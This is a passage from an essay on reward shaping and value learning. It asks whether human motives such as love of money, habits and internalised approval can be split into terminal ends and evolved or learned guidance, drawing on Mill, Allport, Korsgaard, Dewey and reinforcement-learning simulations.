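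Suppose the best plan yields an average of 10 pieces of fruit, so the threshold is 10. If fruit becomes plentiful and the best plan yields 20 while a lazy one yields 15, both plans will nearly always pass the old threshold, and the gatherer will have little reason to prefer the better one. The threshold therefore has to rise to 20. A gatherer whose luck tends to last should compare today's harvest with yesterday's, which makes people get used to good fortune. If the weather affects everyone, the gatherer should also compare with the neighbours. With both kinds of luck, the threshold is

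yesterday's own harvest + neighbours' average today − neighbours' average yesterday.

If the gatherer found 10 pieces yesterday and the neighbours' average rises from 12 to 15, the threshold today is 13. If the neighbours stay at 15 and the gatherer at 10, the threshold falls back to 10 tomorrow, so the gatherer gets used to the neighbours' success too. In this model, happiness depends only on luck once the gatherer is doing as well as possible, and average happiness is the same every day, whether harvests are large or small.

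A variation in the draft shows how this affects the essential part. Suppose that happiness harms the body in proportion to the square of its distance from a neutral level. Happiness then rises linearly with the harvest minus the threshold. If the threshold is yesterday's harvest, the gatherer's reward is today's harvest minus yesterday's, apart from a constant. Without discounting, this is pure shaping, like the reward of the woman restoring her boat, and removing it would leave the gatherer with no interest in fruit or happiness.

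Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested related ideas on simulated agents. The task gives an agent a reward r of 1 for each step at a food source, −1 at a few poisoned squares and 0 elsewhere. The agent learns from a different reward:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, so the second term makes the agent get used to what it expects. The third term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that led to the most task reward. The table gives average totals on a 7 by 7 grid. Lives lasted 2,500 steps when the food stayed in place and 5,000 when it moved every 1,250 steps.

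| What the agent learned from | Food stays | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Comparison with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison with aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Aspirations help because they make the agent explore. With an aspiration level of 0.9, every empty square the agent visits gives about −0.9, while unvisited squares still have an estimated value near 0, so it keeps moving to new ones. An agent with an aspiration level below 0 gets a positive value from squares without food and may never look further. If the level is too high, everything gives a negative value and the agent also learns poorly. Dubey and colleagues treat f as a simple measure of momentary happiness, and on that measure their more successful agents were less happy.

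Only one of the two comparisons is shaping, although they look alike. Subtracting ρ adds the same constant to every reward, and with discounting this leaves the reward in the same shaping class. Any rule that picks one member of each class will therefore give the same essential part as for an agent that simply likes food. If aspirations are only guidance, this is the result the assumption predicts.

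The second term, which represents getting used to things, changes which policies are best. It follows from the learning rule that, once Q has settled, this term has the same effect on choices as dividing the discount factor by 1 + w₂. A weight of 0.9, which was best for this term alone when the food moved, would reduce a discount factor of 0.9 to about 0.47. Such an agent might take a small meal now over a much larger one a few steps later. Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness avoids changing the best policies because it also counts the change in what the agent expects from the future.

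Whether the calculation removes a piece of evolved guidance thus depends on its mathematical form, not on whether the person cares about what it guides them toward. Someone might want to live up to a standard for its own sake, and the calculation would still remove that wish along with the aspiration level.

### Starting from the person's viewpoint

A defender of the assumption can say that all of this confuses how a motive arose with what it is to the person who has it. A man who enjoys sweet food does not usually enjoy it because he thinks it will help him have children, and he may like a dessert just as much after learning that it contains only artificial sweetener. The man in Yudkowsky's example, by contrast, values penicillin instrumentally, so he would stop wanting to give it to his sister as soon as he believed it would not help her.

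This seems right. Something has instrumental value only if somebody values what it leads to, and natural selection doesn't value anything. The fruit gatherer's happiness is a means only in the story about the employer. From the gatherer's viewpoint it may be an end, and the best action can differ between the two viewpoints. Rayo and Becker point out that a gatherer who foresaw the effect of habit might sometimes do better by gathering less today, because a smaller harvest would lower future thresholds. That would be a mistake if the aim were fruit, but perhaps not if it were happiness.

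A motive's origin can still matter as evidence. After learning that the craving for sugar dates from a time when food was scarce, one person may decide to give it no more weight, while another may go on enjoying cake with a clear conscience. Neither is wrong about evolution, but they differ in what they think of the craving, so we still have to consult the person.

If so, we have to divide a person's reward from that person's viewpoint, which creates a problem for the assumption. We would need to know which of the person's motives were terminal before we could say which part of the reward was guidance, but the division was supposed to be how we found that out. In the bird's case, we can call novelty the guidance if we know that the researchers wanted the bird to eat. Without that knowledge, we have only two weights, and the larger one is on novelty, which is the means.

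We could avoid the problem by accepting all of a person's inborn motives as ends. Economists do something similar. Burnham observes that they take preferences as given even though natural selection produced them. This respects the person's viewpoint in most cases, but it makes the division unnecessary for inborn motives, because none of them would count as means. It would also wrongly count the craving for sugar as an end for the person who wants to be rid of it.

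Even a complete list of inborn motives would leave out some human ends. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, accept that natural selection probably shaped many human rewards, but they argue that what people find rewarding varies so much across cultures that learning must play more than a small part.

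## Means that become ends in a person's life

Many learned ends seem to begin as means. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), gives the example of money. Coins are at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want them only for what they can buy. But the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and the first desire can keep growing while a person loses interest in the things money buys. Mill concludes that such a person wants money for itself.

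Mill explains the love of money by association. Money leads to so many pleasures that the thought of having it becomes pleasant too. He explains the love of power, fame and virtue similarly. People first do right because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and some come to love doing right even when it brings them nothing else. Mill approves of this process because acquired pleasures can last longer and fill more of a life than the ones we are born with.

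If Mill is right, a woman might value money as a means when she is 20 and as an end when she is 60. We need to know what happens to her reward function between those ages to tell whether removing the shaping part would reveal the change.

### Two ways to love a coin

Suppose the woman receives a coin. On each later step she can keep it or spend it on bread, and once she has spent it she gets nothing more. The discount factor is 0.9. The table gives her original rewards and two ways they might change.

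| Step | Wants only bread | Enjoys having the coin | Enjoys getting the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the coin | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Keep it for a step | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Spend it on bread | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best plan | Spend it | Keep it forever | Spend it |

In the second column, keeping the coin forever has a return of 0.2/0.1 = 2, more than the 1 she gets from bread. Any pleasure above 0.1 per step is enough that she never spends the coin. Since her best plan has changed, no potential can turn these rewards back into the original ones. She resembles Mill's miser, and her love of money stays in the essential part.

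In the last column, she enjoys receiving the coin, is a little uneasy while she keeps it, and regrets spending it enough to cancel her pleasure in the bread. Getting money is now the only thing she enjoys. These rewards are the original ones plus potential shaping, with a potential of 1 for having the coin and 0 otherwise. She still spends the coin just as before, and removing the shaping can restore her original rewards.

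Both changes fit the statement "she has come to love money", so we can't tell from it where her new motive belongs. We would have to know whether she enjoys having money or only getting it.

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) objects to how Mill describes a means becoming an end. Mill thinks happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end, so he has to say that the miser desires money as a part of happiness. Moore replies that coins cannot be part of a feeling, and that Mill has broken down the distinction between means and ends on which his theory depends.

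This seems a good objection to the claim that happiness is the only end, but it barely weakens Mill's psychology. The woman's reward function can reward having a coin without the coin being part of her feelings. Moore also accuses Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. Similarly, we could at most infer from the essential part of a reward that the miser wants a hoard, not that a hoard is worth wanting.

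### Motives that outlive their origins

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, built a theory of personality on changes like the miser's. Many psychologists of his time traced every adult motive to a few instincts or bodily needs. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but argued that they then become independent, as a tree no longer needs its seed. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote his later definition of an autonomous motive as one whose tensions differ in kind from those it developed from.

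One of his examples is a former sailor who first loved the sea because it gave him a living, and who still longs for it now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money. A third is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the law and her neighbours. She comes to love the child and stands by him even if he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

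These stories are weak evidence because Allport assumes the histories instead of documenting them, and each person might have some other present reason for acting as he does. The banker may miss his old friends, and the miser may feel safer with a chest full of money.

Allport also cites an experiment in which Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid, twice, four days apart. A month after the first application, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats still cleaned their ears far more than other rats did. In another study he cites, rats that had learned a task because they were hungry often went on performing it when they were full. The rats in both studies may only have been acting from habit. Mill thinks people can also keep doing things from habit that they no longer desire.

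The psychologist William McDougall raised another difficulty. If a skill can become a motive, the skills we practise most should become the strongest motives, but hardly anyone feels driven to get dressed. Allport answered that a skill is motivating in itself only while it is incomplete. New drivers are eager to drive, but once they are experienced, they drive to get somewhere. Art, science and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever finishes them.

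This explains why getting dressed does not become a passion, but it also narrows the theory. The sailor presumably mastered his work at sea long before he became a banker, so we need another explanation for what he still finds incomplete. Allport admits exceptions, such as people who like walking for its own sake.

### Means that fuse with their ends

Allport described motives that have become independent of the purposes they once served. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) describe a change in which an activity becomes more closely linked to its goal. They propose that people treat an activity as its own end to the extent that they perceive it and its goal as one thing. They call this means-ends fusion and suggest four causes: the activity and the goal often occur together, the connection between them is unique, they seem similar, and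 the goal is reached soon after the activity.

In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett offered a "Good Player Award" to children who liked drawing. The children kept drawing for the award, but later, when they did not expect another one, they drew much less than before. Fishbach and Woolley, who review the evidence in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, think that the award gave drawing a second goal and so weakened its connection with the first, self-expression. Drawing had been an end and became partly a means, the reverse of what happened to money for Mill's miser.

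Maimaran and Fishbach found something similar with food. They told children aged three to five that carrots or crackers would help them read or count, and the children then ate less. The fusion account is that the extra benefit weakened the link between eating and good taste. A simpler explanation is that the children suspected such useful food would taste bad.

A reward can also make an activity more absorbing. Melnikoff and colleagues had people click tiles in a game for a bonus, and varied how strongly clicking was associated with getting it. A stronger association made the game more absorbing. Another study found that when incentives reduce motivation, the effect does not last long. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that an award is more likely to do harm when people do not expect one for that kind of task, as with the children's drawing.

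In the tile game, the players might say they were enjoying the clicking itself. But if the enjoyment comes from a close association with the bonus, it should weaken when the association does. A fused means can therefore feel like an end without being independent in Allport's sense, because it still depends on something else.

Researchers often measure this kind of motivation by telling people that an experiment is over and seeing whether they continue. Fishbach and Woolley did this with people who were reading a story or looking for the last difference between two pictures. Those who stayed had already been paid, so they were not continuing for the pay. However, a few extra minutes with a puzzle don't show whether someone would want to do puzzles for years without reward. Allport would also say that people are drawn to finish a task simply because it is unfinished.

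### Approval without the approver

Much of what people learn to want begins with other people's approval. A child may start sharing toys because her parents praise her, then keep sharing them when nobody is watching. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a simulated learner to show how this might work.

The learner moves around a 5 by 5 grid with three obstacles and has 20 steps to reach a green square. It loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the square. Ignoring the small discount, the total reward for a trip of four steps forward is 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary learner soon stops going to the square.

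A second learner has an additional network, which it trains on the caregiver's rewards to predict how much reward each action in each state will bring. Its total reward is

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ,

where Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the network's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. When the caregiver leaves, the prediction takes the place of approval, and the learner goes on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver has stayed.

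The internal reward also helps the learner in new situations. After training with one obstacle, the learner practised on grids with five, using only its internal reward. It did better than a learner that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second agent reached its own goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver had left.

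In this model, approval starts as a reward from someone else and becomes part of the learner's own reward function. Removing potential shaping would not remove approval, because without approval the best policy is to stay away from the square. If people internalise approval in this way, the essential parts of their reward functions contain ends they learned from their parents.

A person's terminal values may also contain their parents' mistakes. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward on a twelfth of the usual data, the learner moved in loops that earned more and more internal reward, but it reached the square less often. They also point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, since its part in helping is then over. A simple learner would conclude that the goal is to move boulders. Moving boulders, originally a means, would then last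 as an end for the same reason that helping does.

The internal reward persists because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the prediction network only on rewards from when the caregiver was present, so the caregiver's absence counts as missing information. If they had recorded a reward of 0 for every visit without the caregiver, the network would have come to predict 0, and the learner would have stopped going to the square. The model shows that approval can turn into a lasting end, but it does not show when people treat a lack of approval as missing information and when they treat it as the end of the reward.

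Ainslie suggests that people may not need to copy a caregiver's reward. He proposes that they generate much of their reward themselves and usually attach it to outside events, which need not be rewarding in themselves. This could explain how the banker keeps his love of the sea, but it makes it harder to explain why he attaches reward to the sea and not to banking.

### When the reward stops

Animals seem to stop responding to a simple learned cue once the reward stops following it. Allport concedes that a dog trained to salivate at a bell soon stops if food never follows. A learning rule like the one for habit strength, but tracking reward instead of repetition, explains why. After each bell, the dog moves its estimate of the bell's value towards the reward that follows, so the estimate falls once the food stops.

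Even when a cue seems to have become attractive in itself, its appeal may depend on what it predicts. Some rats, after learning that a lever signals food, approach and bite it. Colaizzi (2020) describes a theory in which such a cue becomes desirable and can produce craving. A rival account is that the rats are still acting on what they expect, since they lose interest in the lever when the reward loses its value.

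Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, imagines the same process in a person's life. An alien removes all the reward that a man gets from the respect of people he admires. At first he still makes jokes, but he no longer enjoys the laughter, and after a while he stops. He has always watched football and thinks of himself as a fan, without realising that this began as a way to fit in with his friends. He loses interest in fitting in, then in being a fan, and months later he stops watching. Byrnes compares the reward to a river that feeds many small streams, which dry up slowly after the river stops flowing.

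In this thought experiment, Allport would probably predict that some of the streams continue. He cites industrial research in which employees worked faster for special incentives and kept up the pace after the incentives ended. He also notes that a single accident can leave someone with a lifelong phobia.

Some of these cases can be explained without an independent motive. In the learning rule, an estimate changes only when the learner meets the cue again. A man who avoids trains after an accident never finds out that they are harmless. The banker no longer goes to sea, so he can't discover whether he enjoys it without the wages. Similarly, the rats in the devaluation experiments had to taste the sugar again before they lost interest. The banker would have to make several voyages to show whether his love of the sea is independent. The mother is a better case for Allport, because she deals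 with her son every day and still loves him.

### Where a changed motive belongs

Writers on how people come to value things disagree widely about whether a motive like the banker's is an end or part of the guidance.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) locates human values in the brain's value function. He starts from the idea that a brain groups situations that have led to reward into concepts, such as "home" or "the sea". These concepts acquire a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that reflects the reward to expect. Sotala suggests that our values are these concepts, and that we value them for their own sake. He contrasts this with Sezener's proposal, which identifies a person's values with their reward function.

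If Sotala is right, the assumption is wrong about where human values are found. Keeping only the optimal advantage function removes the optimal value function as shaping, and the optimal value function is an idealised version of what Sotala calls a person's values.

But Sotala also has to separate intrinsic values, which would survive the loss of the reward that created them, from instrumental values, which would not. An ordinary value function, if kept up to date, would lose both once the reward was gone. Sotala does not explain which concepts survive or why, and he says that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. His definition is plausible as an account of what people feel strongly about, but it relies on the distinction between ends and means that we were trying to draw.

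Byrnes thinks the brain records too little to separate final goals from instrumental ones. It puts both on a single scale of higher and lower value, where they are "all mixed up". Suppose watching football has a value of 5 for two men. For one, 4 comes from the game and 1 from fitting in, and for the other it is the reverse, but the recorded value is the same in both cases.

Byrnes's proposed solution for AI systems is to keep a separate value for each source of reward and add the values up only when making a choice. The two men would then have values of (4, 1) and (1, 4), and we could trace each man's interest to its source. In an August 2021 update, Byrnes wrote that he had come to think the brain already does roughly this. That would support the assumption, since a means could be traced back to the reward behind it, however indirect the connection. It would still not account for a motive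 that persisted after losing its source.

In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey (1939) argues that in practice people judge an aim by what it takes to achieve and by what follows from it, and revise it as they learn. He therefore rejects the idea that we can fix our ends first and then look for means. He retells a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and go on burning down houses to get more. Dewey argues that this would not be absurd if an end had its value regardless of the means.

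We can accept part of this without giving up fixed ends. A reward function can assign 1 to roast pork and −100 to losing a house, and the best policy will then not sacrifice the house for the pork. Dewey's point about revision is the more serious challenge. If the banker's wants change as he learns what he gives up by living at sea, he may have no settled reward function to divide into shaping and non-shaping parts. The assumption would then describe at most what he wants at the moment.

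In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) separates two questions that the other sources tend to treat as one: whether we value something for its own sake or as a means, and whether it has its value in itself or only under some condition. For example, people may want a beautifully enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but only because pans are useful to them.

A reward function can represent someone who values an enamelled pan as an end, but only while she can cook with it. She gets a reward for having the pan only in states where she can cook. If she loses her kitchen for good, she loses interest in the pan, just as she would if she had valued it only for frying eggs. To tell the two cases apart, we can let her keep the kitchen and offer her a plain pan that works equally well. If she still prefers the enamelled one, she values something about it besides its usefulness.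 On Korsgaard's distinction, then, a person can value something as an end even if she stops valuing it when it is no longer useful.

The table applies these views to the banker.

| View | His love of the sea | Side of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Allport | A motive that no longer needs its origin | End |
| Sotala | A concept with a learned pleasant feeling | Value function, though he may value it for its own sake |
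| Byrnes | A learned value that some reward supports | Means, unless the sea itself is rewarding |
| Dewey | An aim he may revise as he learns its costs | No fixed side |
| Korsgaard | Something he may value for its own sake under a condition | Possibly an end, even if it could vanish |

What happened on the voyages could help settle the factual disagreement between Allport and Byrnes, but it would not resolve the problems that Dewey and Korsgaard raise.

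### If it led to nothing further

A defender of the assumption could reply that people can largely tell their means from their ends by reflecting. No matter how a motive began, we can ask the person whether they would still want the thing if it led to nothing further. On this view, whatever they would still want after careful reflection is an end.

In the theory, the question is equivalent to considering only the reward for a step itself, as on the last step before a deadline, when nothing follows. The woman who enjoys having a coin would still care about having one she could never spend, unlike the woman who wants only bread.

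But reflection and the removal of shaping can give different answers. The woman in the last column of the coin table would enjoy getting a coin even if it bought nothing, as long as that enjoyment is part of her reward. She would answer yes, so getting money would count as an end on reflection, but removing the shaping would leave only bread as an end. If the defender relies on her answer, the calculation gives the wrong result for her.

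Her answer might also change with her mood, as Mill's did. Mill writes in *Autobiography* (1873) that he had made reforming the world the object of his life. In the autumn of 1826, already in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. His answer was "No!", and he felt he had nothing left to live for.

Mill blamed his education. It had taught him to associate pleasure with the general good, but it had also made him analyse everything, and he thought that analysis wears away desires that rest only on association. If he was right, a person who tries to identify an end by reflection may destroy it. His experience is also a difficulty for Allport's view. Mill had chosen his aim partly because nobody could ever complete it, but it still lost its appeal.

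The defender could say that Mill was depressed and that we should trust only calm reflection. This is reasonable, since within about six months he had begun to take pleasure in ordinary things and in working for the public good again. But Mill came out of the crisis believing that although happiness is the end of life, people find it only by pursuing something else, such as art or other people's happiness, as an end in itself. On that theory, loving art is a means to happiness that works only for people who do not treat it as one. Someone who reflected on why they loved art could truthfully say either that they loved it for its own sake or that it made them happy.

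For money, the question usually has a clear answer. Suppose every shop has closed and all banknotes become worthless at midnight. Most people would see no point in acquiring another banknote that evening. A miser might still want one, which would be good reason to accept Mill's description of him, provided he really believed the notes would be worthless and wasn't keeping them in case the government changed its mind.

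The answer is less stable for a craft. A cabinetmaker may say that she would go on making chairs without pay, like Allport's workman, who does careful work even when it loses him money. But she may also say that she would not make a chair that someone will burn as soon as she finishes it. Perhaps she values the work for its own sake, but only on condition that somebody can sit on the chair, as Korsgaard's account allows. Or perhaps she was wrong that she would work without pay. Her answer depends on whether we remove the pay or the chair's use, and she may not know which is the right test.

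We can easily imagine friendship without some of its consequences. Most people would want to keep a friend who could no longer do them any favours, and many would spend a last evening with one who was leaving for good. This supports the defender, because it shows that people want something from friendship besides its usefulness. But if we also take away the pleasure of the friend's company, the shared plans and any effect on how the friend's life goes, we are no longer describing a friendship. If someone can't say whether they would still want what is left, that doesn't mean they haven't reflected enough, because the question is no longer about the thing they value.
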